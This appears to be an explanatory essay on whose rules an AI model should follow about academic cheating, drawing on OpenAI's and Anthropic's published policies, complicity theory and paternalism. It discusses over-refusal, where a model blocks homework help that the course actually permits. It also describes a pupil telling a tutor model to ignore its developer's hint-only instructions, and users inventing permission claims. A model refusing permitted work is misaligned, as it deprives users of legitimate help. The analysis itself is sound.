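# Whose rules an AI assistant should follow on what counts as cheating

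## What counts as cheating, and who sets the rules

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer questions and write text or computer code on request. People use them for coursework, exam preparation, hiring tests and papers for publication. Most of these settings have rules about how much help a person may take, but many people are unsure what the rules are. Gecker (2025), in *ChatGPT bans evolve into 'AI literacy' as colleges scramble*, reported on Lily Brown, a college sophomore who outlines essays with ChatGPT and reads its summaries of difficult texts. Her syllabi prohibit using AI to write essays or "to form thoughts". She could not tell whether this rules out making an outline with AI or asking it to improve an essay she wrote in her own words. Students often avoid asking their teachers, because admitting to any AI use might mark them as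 cheaters.

The answers to Brown's questions depend entirely on the rules of her courses, since the same act can be allowed in one class and count as cheating in another. Gecker found that some teachers welcome the writing tool Grammarly as a grammar check, while others in the same school forbid it because it also offers to rewrite sentences.

### Green's definition of cheating

The legal scholar Stuart Green argues in "Cheating" (*Law and Philosophy*, 2004) that people cheat when they break a fair and fairly enforced rule to gain an advantage over others bound by the same rule.

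Cheating requires a rule that somebody has made. Looking up a formula is cheating in a closed-book exam but not in an open-book one. The rule must be fair and fairly enforced, so it isn't cheating to break a ban that a teacher applies only to students she dislikes. The person must also be trying to gain something by breaking the rule. Gecker describes a student at Carnegie Mellon University, still learning English, who wrote an assignment in his own language and ran it through the translation tool DeepL. He did not realise that the tool also altered his language, and an AI detector flagged the result. He may have broken a rule, but he was not trying to gain anything by breaking it, so on Green's account he did not cheat. There must also be other people who accepted the same limit, such as classmates or rival applicants, so someone who fills in a crossword at home with the answers open is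 "cheating" only in a joking sense.

The general concept of cheating therefore stays the same, but whoever makes the rules decides which acts count. Even an AI company that bans "academic dishonesty" in general terms has to rely on someone else's rules to determine what the ban covers.

The requirement of fair enforcement gives some support to the familiar excuse that "everyone does it." If nobody enforces a rule and everybody under it has stopped following it, a person who breaks it gains no advantage over anyone, and Green's conditions may no longer hold. But the claim has to be true, because if even one student in a class still follows the rule, the others gain an advantage over that student.

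Philosophers of sport have had a similar debate for decades, mostly about the strategic foul, in which a player breaks a rule on purpose because the gain outweighs the penalty. According to Imbrišević's *The Strategic Foul and Contract Law* (2018), defenders hold that the "ethos" of a game, its conventions and informal rules, must supplement the written rules, while critics call the deliberate breach morally wrong or a form of cheating. Students who pass solutions around have an ethos in this sense, but the parallel is loose because both teams and the referee know that strategic fouls happen, whereas a lecturer may not know about the class group chat.

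According to Human Kinetics' *Competition and fair play*, the philosopher Nicholas Dixon instead defines cheating as deceitful rule breaking and classes trash talk and strategic fouls as mere gamesmanship. A student who ignores a ban on AI code but says so in a comment at the top of the file would not be cheating by Dixon's definition, but might be by Green's. Green's definition is more useful here because the rule already exists when the student asks for help, while any deceit usually comes later, when the student hands in the work.

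Plagiarism, which means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own, is distinct from cheating. A student who smuggles notes into an exam but writes every sentence herself is cheating without plagiarising. A blogger who copies a paragraph without credit is plagiarising, even though he has no competitors bound by the same rule.

The other wrong is deceiving an assessor, the person or body that will judge the work and rely on it as evidence of what its author can do. This can happen even when no rule is broken. Suppose an employer sends out a programming test and says nothing about AI. If an applicant submits an AI assistant's solution without saying so, the employer may overestimate the applicant's skill. A student can also break a rule for advantage without deceiving anyone, for example by openly continuing to write after the invigilator calls time.

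When a student hands in AI-written work, deception, plagiarism and rule-breaking often occur together, which is probably why people use the words interchangeably. Disclosure removes the deception and usually the plagiarism, but a student who discloses AI-written code has still broken a flat ban on it.

### Where the line lies, who may draw it and who enforces it

In November 2009 France beat Ireland to a place at the football World Cup after Thierry Henry handled the ball in the build-up to the deciding goal and the referee missed it. Nobody disputed that outfield players may not handle the ball, or who had the right to make that rule, but the rule was not enforced. An essay on the match in The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes a sport's rules from its code of fair play and from its referees' powers, and argues that people can often play fair while breaking a game's rules.

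Arguments about AI and schoolwork need a similar separation between three questions. The first is about content, or where the line lies, such as whether a student may take an explanation, an outline or a finished paragraph. The second is about authority, or who may draw the line. The candidates are rule-setters, a term that covers any body or group that claims its rules govern a piece of work, such as a teacher, a university, an exam authority, an employer, a state or a circle of classmates. The third is who should enforce the rules. A person can think a lecturer's ban on AI code is foolish, accept that the lecturer has every right to impose it, and still deny that a software company should police it. When Jolie Lahey, an 11th grader in Gecker's report, calls her teachers' "No AI" policies outdated, she is objecting to where the line lies and doesn't dispute her teachers' authority to draw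 it.

Schools already do a lot of enforcement. Casey Cuny, Lahey's former English teacher, has his students do most of their writing in class, where he watches their laptop screens from his desktop and can lock them. Emily DeJeu of Carnegie Mellon's business school has replaced written homework with quizzes in a browser students cannot leave. Work done at home is harder to police. Rebekah Fitzsimmons, who chairs an AI faculty committee at the same university, told Gecker that AI use is hard to spot and harder to prove, and that staff now hesitate to point out violations because they fear accusing students unfairly.

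A teacher knows the rule but rarely sees the help an assistant gives, and the assistant usually gives it without knowing the rule. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and seldom knows the user's full situation, how its answer will be used later, or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

Refusal is the bluntest way for an assistant to enforce a rule, and there are milder ones:

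- It can limit its help, for instance by explaining a mistake without writing the correction.
- It can ask which rules apply before it does anything.
- It can warn the user that the help may break a rule, and then give it.
- It can require disclosure, say by writing code only with a comment that records where the code came from.

An assistant can refuse, ask a question or warn the user, and a mistake has different consequences in each case. If it refuses a request that breaks no applicable rule, which researchers call over-refusal, the user goes without legitimate help. A needless question adds one message to the conversation, though the answer is only reliable if the user is honest. A warning leaves the decision with the user. An assistant may also do none of these, or even offer to do more of the work. In Gecker's example, ChatGPT lists ideas for an essay on *The Great Gatsby* and then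 offers to draft the introduction.

### Whose instructions an assistant takes

Three parties can normally tell an assistant what to do. The provider is the company that trains the model. The deployer, which OpenAI calls the "developer" and Anthropic calls the "operator", is the company or institution that sets the assistant up for its own users and can give it standing instructions. The user is the person who types the request. When their instructions conflict, the provider's take priority over the deployer's, and the deployer's over the user's.

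OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document describing how its models should behave, ranks instructions in five levels. The highest level consists of "root" rules, mostly prohibitions, which nobody can override in a conversation. They cover areas such as catastrophic risks, physical harm and violations of law. The next level is "system" rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by a user's age. The developer's instructions rank third and the user's fourth. The lowest level is guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

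OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms, which bears on cheating. A course's rule about AI code could count as such a norm, but so could classmates' habit of sharing answers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, pointed out that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

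Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names the same three parties and calls them "principals". The full document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people such as third parties in a conversation, whose interests should count but whose instructions should not. It also says Claude should respect a user's right to decide things within the user's "own life and purview". If Claude dislikes the way a user wants a bug fixed, for example, it can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix as requested. Mowshowitz quotes a comparable passage from the new Model Spec, which says the model may raise considerations the user might regret ignoring, but should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Whether graded work falls wholly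 within a student's purview is a large part of the dispute.

The assessor has no formal role in either scheme. If a student pastes the course policy into a request, OpenAI's 2025 rules give the quoted text no authority of its own. The model has to follow the policy only if someone with authority, such as the student, tells it to. If the university itself deploys the model, however, it can put the same policy in the standing instructions, which outrank the student's.

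These documents describe intended behaviour. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always live up to them.

### An invented example: the exchange student

In this invented case, an exchange student is taking a programming course at a host university. One graded assignment is a program that reads a bus timetable and prints the next departure. The program gives wrong answers late in the evening because one function treats 00:10 as earlier than 23:50. The student pastes the function into a general-purpose assistant and asks it to fix the code. No deployer has given the assistant instructions about coursework.

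Three parties have a claim to set the rules for the assignment. The lecturer of the host course lets students use AI to explain errors but not to write code. The home university, which will count the course toward the student's degree, permits AI-written code if the student discloses it. The classmates share fixes and see nothing wrong with it.

| Rule-setter | AI explains the error | AI writes the repair, student discloses it | AI writes the repair, student does not disclose it |
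|---|---|---|---|
| Host course | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Home university | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Classmates | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Green's definition does not determine which row applies. The host lecturer seems the more obvious assessor because they will mark the program, but the home university will also rely on that mark when it awards credit.

The request comes in three versions, with identical code each time:

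- In the silent version, the student says nothing about rules. The assistant has to work out from the code and the wording whether this is coursework at all.
- In the permission version, the student says that the rules allow the help. The student may be lying, or may have misread the syllabus, or may sincerely have the home university's policy in mind.
- In the custom version, the student says that the course forbids the help but that everyone does it. Here the assistant knows about the ban, and what it cannot check is whether the class has really abandoned it.

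There are four main answers to whose rules the assistant should follow. Under a single standard, the provider applies the same limits on help to every user, regardless of the host course's or home university's rules. Under user deference, the student decides what help is legitimate and is responsible for that decision. Under institution deference, the assistant follows the rules of the body that assesses the work. The fourth answer draws on legal pluralism, the study of situations in which several systems of rules, only some of which come from the state, govern the same people at once. Under this approach, the assistant weighs the claims of the host course, the home university and the classmates against one another.

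## The case for one standard for all users

Under a single standard, if a student in Toronto can't get a finished essay from an assistant, neither can a student in Tallinn. People who hold this view can accept that schools have different rules and still think a company should decide its own conduct in advance.

### Why treat every user alike

People can mislead an assessor in much the same way anywhere in the world, and the damage may reach people who never shared the local custom. Suppose a nursing student has an assistant answer a take-home test on drug doses and tells her college she worked alone. The college passes her, and a hospital abroad later hires her because of that pass. The risk to her patients is the same whether or not her classmates thought sharing answers was normal.

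A single standard is also fairer to people who compete with each other. Two applicants from different countries might ask the same assistant to write their personal statements for the same scholarship. If the assistant guesses that ghostwritten statements are normal in one country and shameful in the other, it might write one applicant's statement and give the other only advice. The company would then have given one of them an advantage, though the scholarship committee meant to compare them on equal terms.

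A published rule also makes an assistant's behaviour more predictable. OpenAI argues that publishing how a model should behave helps people tell whether its behaviour is intended or a bug, and that specific guidance reduces variation across similar prompts. If students knew before term that an assistant would explain errors in graded code but never write the fix, they could plan for that, and lecturers could design assignments around it.

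Finally, a standard that depends on the user's account of the situation lets users gain by lying. If an assistant will write a program it had refused to write once a student says "my lecturer allows this", a student whose lecturer bans such help can get the program by lying, while one who admits to the ban is refused. The phrase is easy to copy, and classmates would soon pass it around.

A company could in principle check such claims. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets people apply for adjusted access through a "Cyber Verification Program" if real-time safeguards interfere with their legitimate computer security work. It names a similar programme for the life sciences, but none for coursework. Checking the syllabus of every student who asks for help with a function would be much more work, and much less would be at stake.

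### What an assistant's contribution makes it answerable for

A company might also want a standard because it doesn't want to take part in other people's wrongdoing. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote a book about this kind of involvement. Their précis of it, also titled *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal. If someone overlooks a wrong and this contributes nothing to it, they may be less than complicit.

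The book itself, Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), sets three minimum conditions for complicity:

- The contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental.
- The contributor knows that the act contributes to what the other person is doing, or is culpably ignorant of it.
- The contributor knows that what the other person is doing is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of that.

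Lepora and Goodin argue that a person can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. They compare this to giving money to a Boy Scout at the door, which contributes to the troop's project without making the donor a member. By the same reasoning, a company whose assistant writes a student's forbidden essay can't excuse itself by saying it never wanted anyone to cheat.

Ignorance is an excuse only up to a point. Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible for what they "could and should have known", meaning what they were able to find out and ought to have made the effort to find out. An assistant can't know what a lecturer is thinking, but it can ask whether the work is for a course. How often it should ask depends on how strongly the request suggests graded work and how much a needless question would annoy users whose work isn't graded.

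This theory of blame can be applied without treating the model as a moral agent, since the company decides how the model responds and can answer for that decision. The company knows that some of the code its assistant writes will be used in coursework that forbids it, but it doesn't know which requests those are. It therefore matters a great deal whether this general knowledge satisfies Lepora and Goodin's conditions or whether the contributor has to know about the particular wrong. If general knowledge is enough, every maker of a useful tool bears some blame for its misuse.

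Complicity comes in degrees. The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their measure of blame as an equation:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which combines how voluntarily and how knowingly they acted. B is how bad the principal wrong is, C is the extent of the contribution, and S is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but acts under coercion, so both R and the blame are zero.

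The exchange student says that the course forbids AI-written code but that everyone uses it. If the assistant writes the repair anyway, R is high because the student has just mentioned the ban. B is small because one repaired function in one assignment is a minor wrong. C is fairly large because the repair is what the student lacked, but it could be larger. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential only if the wrong depends on it in "every suitably nearby possible world", and this student could have got a fix from classmates. S is zero if neither the company nor its assistant wants the student to break the rule. The result is some blame, but not much.

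If the assistant only explains the error, B is zero because the host course allows explanations, so the assistant isn't contributing to a wrong. B would also be zero if the assistant repaired the code in a course that permits AI-written code. Lepora and Goodin's theory of complicity therefore gives an assistant a reason to refuse only when the user is doing something wrong, which in coursework usually depends on the local rule. The theory can't justify refusing students whose lecturers allow the help.

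An assistant doesn't always have to refuse, even when helping would contribute to a wrong. Lepora and Goodin allow that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice on balance, as when an aid agency has to supply a warlord to feed starving people. They only insist that the contributor admit to it. A company that keeps its assistant helpful to honest users, knowing that some others will misuse it, could defend itself this way.

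### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

Each company has a very short worldwide rule that covers cheating. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, list "academic dishonesty" among forbidden uses but don't define it. A copy of the policies printed in November 2025 has the same two words. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions changes on model training, minors, high-stakes uses, national security and access intermediaries, but none on schoolwork.

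Anthropic has changed its wording on academic cheating twice. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) named plagiarism and "other forms of academic dishonesty". Its *Usage Policy* (2024) kept the phrase almost unchanged but moved it to a different heading. Anthropic later replaced "academic dishonesty" with a clause about permission and attribution, which appears in the current policy. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, gives 12 November 2026 as the current policy's effective date.

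| Policy | Forbidden use | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | "Plagiarize or engage in other forms of academic dishonesty" | Deceptive or misleading content |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | "Plagiarize or engage in academic dishonesty" | Fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | "Plagiarize or submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution" | Fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices |
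| OpenAI, November 2026 | "academic dishonesty" | Empower people |

Anthropic and OpenAI list cheating under headings that suggest different ideas of what is wrong with it. Anthropic first treated it as deception and then as something closer to fraud. OpenAI puts it among uses that manipulate or deceive people or interfere with "their ability to get an education". OpenAI doesn't say whether that means the education of the student who cheats or that of the classmates.

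Anthropic's newer clause is broader because it covers AI-assisted work that anyone submits anywhere, including a job applicant's programming test or a researcher's journal article. It is also narrower because it leaves out other kinds of academic dishonesty, such as a student's plan to hide notes in a calculator.

The word "or" is also a problem. Someone who goes out "without a hat or coat" has neither, and if the clause is read the same way, it forbids only work that has neither permission nor attribution. The exchange student could then hand in an AI-written repair as long as a comment disclosed it, even though the host course bans all AI-written code. But Anthropic doesn't define "proper", and if it means whatever the assessor requires, disclosure wouldn't be enough.

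### Rules by reference

These clauses are general prohibitions that apply to every user but take their detail from other people's rules. A law requiring motorists to obey posted speed limits works the same way. The same law applies across the whole country, but the limit varies from street to street.

For coursework, the syllabus usually shows whether students may use AI. The University of Southern California told teachers in its *Faculty Guidance* on the introduction of ChatGPT Edu that they remain in control of AI policies in their own classes as long as they comply with university requirements. Two students there could therefore submit identical AI-assisted essays, one with permission and one without, and only the student without permission would break Anthropic's rule.

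Anthropic uses the same technique elsewhere in its policy. It forbids breaking the laws "in your jurisdiction" and looking for vulnerabilities in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner". But for some subjects it sets the standard itself. It defines a minor as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction", even if the age of majority in the user's country is lower.

Under a fixed standard for cheating, the company that makes the assistant would list the forbidden acts, such as writing code for graded assignments or answering questions during a live exam, and apply the list whatever the lecturer thought.

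Anthropic once had a rule that came close to a single standard for all users. Its 2023 and 2024 policies forbade users from impersonating a human by "presenting results as human-generated". Taken literally, this would forbid a student from handing in AI-written text as her own even if her teacher didn't care. The current policy doesn't include those words. Its closest clause covers people who impersonate others or invent fake personas to mislead audiences about where content came from.

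Defenders of a single standard often don't say which kind they want, and their arguments don't all support the same kind. Predictability favours the fixed list. OpenAI points out that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people couldn't debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions. The term "academic dishonesty" has the same problem, because a student who reads it still doesn't know whether the assistant will write an outline. The worry that users will invent stories also favours the fixed list, because a rule that depends on permission gives users a reason to claim they have it.

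Fairness between competitors supports a rule by reference, under which the assistant follows the limits set by each competition's organisers. The scholarship applicants should all face the limits the scholarship committee has set, but fairness doesn't require those limits to match the ones in a programming competition that allows AI. Concern about complicity supports the same rule, because an assistant can't be complicit in cheating if no rule has been broken.

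The argument from deception partly supports a single standard. It justifies a short fixed list of prohibited acts that conceal the assistant's part, such as drafting a false declaration that the student worked alone. Whether other acts mislead an assessor depends on what the assessor already assumes. For example, a lecturer who expects the whole class to use AI is not misled by an essay that doesn't mention it.

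A longer fixed list would also have to draw a line, and any line will be wrong for many users. Gecker found teachers in the same school who disagreed about Grammarly. A company that adopts the stricter teacher's rule withholds help the other teacher welcomes, while one that adopts the looser rule allows help the stricter teacher objects to. A rule by reference avoids this problem, but it returns most decisions about what counts as cheating to the institutions. In practice it comes close to institution deference, even though a company issues the rule.

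### Breaking the policy and getting a refusal

A usage policy binds the user, so a ban in it doesn't mean that the assistant will refuse. Anthropic's terms of service require users to warrant that what they submit will not violate its Acceptable Use Policy. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or restrict or end their access. OpenAI likewise warns that people who break its rules may lose access to its systems, and lets them appeal.

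OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the separate question of how the model should respond. It describes the company's usage policies as expectations for how people should use OpenAI's products. Cheating on an assignment is not among the harms that the *Model Spec* gives as the main concern of its highest-level rules.

The limits on what an assistant produces don't always match the rules on what its user may do. Anthropic notes that its real-time safeguards may block an output even though the user hasn't violated the policy. An assistant can also properly write a practice essay for a student who later hands it in as her own. The student breaks the policy when she submits the essay, after the assistant has finished its work.

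A company could keep one worldwide rule for its users and still let its assistant help in most doubtful cases, with the user responsible for any breach. The mention of "academic dishonesty" in OpenAI's policy therefore doesn't by itself prove that ChatGPT must refuse to write essays.

### How far OpenAI lets a country change the rules

OpenAI limits how far it will adapt its models to particular countries, a practice it calls localization. In the 2025 Model Spec, it commits that, except to comply with local law, localization will never override any principle above the "guideline" level, the lowest of the spec's five levels of authority.

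The commitment covers the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow it. A university that runs ChatGPT for its own students can therefore adapt it more freely than OpenAI allows itself to in the public version.

OpenAI repeated the commitment in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), adding that localization may affect language or tone but can't change the substance or balance of facts. It also said in the post that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", and described a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. The two statements are compatible if local norms shape only what the binding rules leave open.

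The next revision seems to have kept the limit. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the entry for 18 August 2026 lists changes on false premises, outdated guidance, the model's capabilities and limits, and teenagers' relationships with the assistant. None of these changes is about localization, though the entry also mentions a few small changes that it doesn't describe. The October 2026 rewrite kept the hierarchy that the limit depends on, and its new default on social norms is a kind of rule by reference.

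This limit gives only partial support to a single standard on cheating. It protects only rules that OpenAI has placed above the guideline level, and OpenAI prefers to keep as many rules as possible at the guideline level, partly to avoid paternalism. The limit would stop a national edition of ChatGPT from relaxing a ban on writing graded code only if OpenAI had made that ban a binding rule. The limit also concerns how OpenAI adapts a product for a whole country, so it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when one student mentions one syllabus.

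### The exchange student under a single standard

Suppose a company adopts this fixed rule: with graded work, the assistant explains errors and never writes the repair.

In the permission version, where the student says the rules allow the help, the assistant ignores the claim and only explains the error, which is exactly what the host course allows. In the custom version, it does the same regardless of what the classmates do. The rule works well in both cases, but partly by luck. If the host lecturer had allowed AI-written code, the same answer to the permission version would have withheld help that the course allowed.

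The case is harder when the student pastes in a function with a bug and doesn't say what it's for. Professional programmers do this all day, and the fixed rule covers only graded work. If the company extended the rule to all code, it would make the assistant useless for programmers. If it doesn't, the assistant has to guess whether the timetable program is homework, and a student who wants the repair can lie that it's a hobby project instead of lying that the lecturer allows the help. I think this is the most serious weakness in the case for a fixed list, because one of the list's main attractions was that students couldn't get around it with an invented story.

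A rule by reference gives different results. In the custom version, the student has admitted that the course forbids the repair, and classmates cannot give "proper permission" for work that a lecturer will grade. Writing an undisclosed repair would meet all of Lepora and Goodin's conditions for complicity. In the permission version, the result depends on whose permission counts, because the home university allows a disclosed repair and the host course forbids it. Neither company's policy provides a way to choose between them.

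In the silent version, the assistant doesn't know of any ban. If the student had also pasted a heading such as "Assignment 3, 20 marks", the assistant would have had more reason to ask about one, and its ignorance would be harder to excuse. But the student pasted only a function, which gives the assistant much less reason to ask.

### Whose idea of authorship

Critics can object that a worldwide standard applies one culture's idea of authorship to everyone. The expectation that work should be one person's unaided effort, in that person's own words, is a convention. Some communities may value faithful reproduction of a respected text, or see a solution as belonging to the group that worked it out. A company in San Francisco that treats these practices as dishonest imposes the norms of its own schooling on people who never agreed to them.

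This objection is strong against a long, fixed list of rules. A company that forbids its assistant to write any paragraph of any assignment is deciding what students everywhere should be able to do alone, even where the teacher, the class and the future employer all disagree.

It does much less damage to a ban on misleading assessors, because that ban doesn't depend on any theory of authorship. If a teacher and a class both understand that homework is a group product, a student who hands in the group's solution deceives nobody. Sending the same solution to an employer who has asked for individual work is deceptive, whatever the student's culture says about authorship. A defender could add that some norms against deception hold across nearly all communities, as business ethicists claim of what they call hypernorms.

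The objection is even easier to answer for a rule by reference, which takes its idea of authorship from whoever sets the assignment. The exchange student's lecturer may have a narrow view of what counts as the student's own work, but that is the host course's view, and the student chose to enrol there.

Without a single standard, an assistant with no stated rule would still apply some default, which may be just as foreign to the user and harder to see. If it tried to respect culture by guessing a student's values from a name or language, it would often insult the student. It could also get the rule wrong, since a Korean student at a Canadian university has to follow that university's exam rules.

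## The case for leaving the decision to the user

An assistant that can't see the syllabus could let the user, who can, decide what help is legitimate. Under this approach, called user deference, the user is also responsible if the decision is wrong. The assistant writes the essay or fixes the code as asked, much as a bookshop sells a book of model answers without asking why the buyer wants it. People who hold this view can still think cheating is wrong, but they don't think the assistant should be the one to stop it.

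### What the user knows

A request for 800 words on the causes of the revolutions of 1848 may come from a student with an essay due, or from her teacher, who wants a mediocre sample for the class to critique. It might also come from a museum employee who needs text for a wall panel, or from a retired dentist who is curious. All four could word the request identically, so an assistant that refuses it to stop the student from cheating also turns away the other three, and even the student may have permission. Each of them knows who will read the text and what that reader expects, while the assistant usually doesn't know either.

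Adults also get to choose what they learn. An electrician taking a business certificate may care about the bookkeeping module but not the essay on leadership theory. Spending his evenings on bookkeeping instead may be a poor choice, but people often make poor choices about their own education without asking permission.

Another argument is that the student is responsible for any dishonesty. Many universities have students sign a statement that the work is their own, and if the statement is false, the student who signed it told the lie. A passage an assistant writes about the revolutions of 1848 contains no false claim about who wrote it. Similarly, if a taxpayer leaves rental income off a return, nobody blames the company that made the spreadsheet. But an accountant who prepares the return after the client has mentioned the hidden rent could be blamed, and an assistant is closer to the accountant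 when the student has just told it about a ban on AI help.

### OpenAI's argument for latitude

In its March 2026 post on the Model Spec, OpenAI says that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. The models should follow instructions in order of rank, even when some people would dislike the result in a particular case. If OpenAI trained them to obey or refuse according to its own view of what benefits society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is mainly about how much power this would give one company. A teacher who disapproves of AI-written outlines affects the thirty students in her class, but a company that trained the same disapproval into its model would affect every student who uses it.

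OpenAI also expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, so it wants to restrict intellectual freedom only where it thinks that is necessary for the whole range of people who will use its models. Telephone companies similarly don't listen in on calls to catch students sharing answers.

This argument rules out some alternatives better than it supports deferring to the user. A company that ships a fixed list of forbidden homework help does replace everyone else's view of education with its own. But a company that tells its assistant to respect each lecturer's rule leaves the judgment to the lecturer, so it decides little itself. A policy of writing every essay on request is also a value judgment that affects every classroom. OpenAI partly concedes this when it calls the meaning of "helpful and safe" a product of value-laden decisions.

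OpenAI's dislike of paternalism is also why its October 2025 Model Spec favors guidelines, which are rules that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the assistant to play a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. If a company made "explain before you solve" such a guideline, a student could override it by writing "just the code, please".

### Good intentions and homework

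The October 2025 edition has no rule on coursework cheating, so its general principles apply. OpenAI tells the model to assume that users are much like an average, reasonable person and mean well, and to refuse only when a binding rule requires it. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first asking about the ethics of tobacco. OpenAI also lists enforcing laws or morality among the goals a model must not adopt.

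OpenAI makes an exception for what it calls illicit behaviour. If a user reveals an illicit purpose, the model should refuse even if it would have given the same information to someone else. It may calculate the volume of a sphere for a person who merely asks, but not for one who wants to know how much explosive to buy for a spherical bomb. When the purpose is unclear, the model should normally help, and it should never ask about the purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. An assistant that follows this rule can ask a student whether she wants a problem explained or fixed, but it can't ask whether the work is homework to decide whether to help.

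It is less clear whether breaking a lecturer's rule counts as illicit, because OpenAI doesn't define the word. Its examples include getting away with shoplifting and making a bomb, which are very different from writing an essay. OpenAI also deals with misuse of otherwise harmless output mainly by enforcing its usage policies, which ban academic dishonesty. It therefore seems more likely that "illicit" doesn't cover breaking a course rule, and if so, such a rule gives the model no reason to refuse.

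A model that leaves the decision to the user can still raise a concern. By default, OpenAI has its models assume that users want to learn and improve in the long run. If a request seems to conflict with a long-term goal like this, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. In one example, a user who has talked about saving for a house wants to resign the next day, and the model mentions the down payment before it drafts the letter. It could do much the same for a student who asks for an essay a week before a closed-book exam on the same topic.

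Two of the examples involve schoolwork. In one, a developer has set up the model as an algebra tutor that gives hints but never full solutions, and a ninth-grader tells it to ignore those instructions. The model should keep to hints because the developer's instructions outrank the pupil's. In the other, a user asks for help with an algebra problem while a television is on in the background, and OpenAI counts it as an error if the model suggests turning the television off. Neither example requires the model to judge how children should do homework.

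Mowshowitz found the October 2026 edition philosophically and practically similar to the old one, so the older reasoning remains a fair guide. He also complained that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The new edition makes human agency one of five core values, and Newsroom America reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It could use a difficult example about homework, because an assistant that writes the electrician's leadership essay respects his choice but does nothing for his understanding.

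The new edition also calls for more judgment from models. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values so they can handle situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent. Newsroom America adds that the value of "care" includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. Those affected include classmates and examiners, so care involves more than doing what the user asks.

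### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew the standard distinction between soft and hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). A soft paternalist would stop people from harming themselves only if their choice is not substantially voluntary, or while finding out whether it is. A hard paternalist would also overrule competent adults who know what they are doing. Feinberg defended the soft version and thought it hardly counted as paternalism.

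John Stuart Mill's example of the bridge shows the difference between soft and hard paternalism. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he then learns of the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him, provided he is in his right mind, but a hard paternalist may still hold him back.

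Feinberg was writing about criminal law, which threatens people with punishment. An assistant that declines to write an essay threatens nobody, and the student can still write it herself. But the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000) that paternalism doesn't need coercion. A refusal to help can be paternalistic if the helper substitutes his own judgment for someone else's on a matter that is hers to decide. Shiffrin's main case is a court that refuses to enforce a grossly unfair contract. The court may want to protect the weaker party from her own bargain, or it may not want to help the stronger party exploit her. Only the first motive is paternalistic.

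An assistant might refuse to write a student's essay for several reasons, and not all of them are paternalistic. If it refuses because she would learn more by writing the essay herself, and she is an adult who understands that, the refusal is a mild form of hard paternalism. If it refuses because she may not know that her course bans AI, the motive is soft paternalism, but a warning would be enough. If it refuses to protect her classmates, it isn't being paternalistic, so objections to paternalism don't apply.

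Deferring to the user is harder to defend when a student asks for an essay at two in the morning with a deadline at nine. Feinberg accepted that voluntariness comes in degrees, that fatigue and pressure reduce it, and that the standard should rise with the size of the possible harm. By that standard, a tired student's choice is probably voluntary enough for one essay. But she may have asked the assistant in September never to write her essays for her. Under OpenAI's rule that later instructions replace earlier ones, her request in November would normally take precedence. A defender of user deference still has to decide which request should count as the user's decision.

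Soft paternalism is easier to defend for teenagers, because almost everyone accepts that children's choices need more supervision. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version for users aged 13 to 17. The company places people in it automatically if they state an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, a feature called Study Mode can take students through a problem with questions and hints, and reminders can steer them toward doing homework themselves. Adults placed in the teen version by mistake can leave it by verifying their age. A 17-year-old in her first year of university may therefore get hints where her 18-year-old classmate gets an answer, even though their lecturer marks them both by the same rules.

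### Postplagiarism

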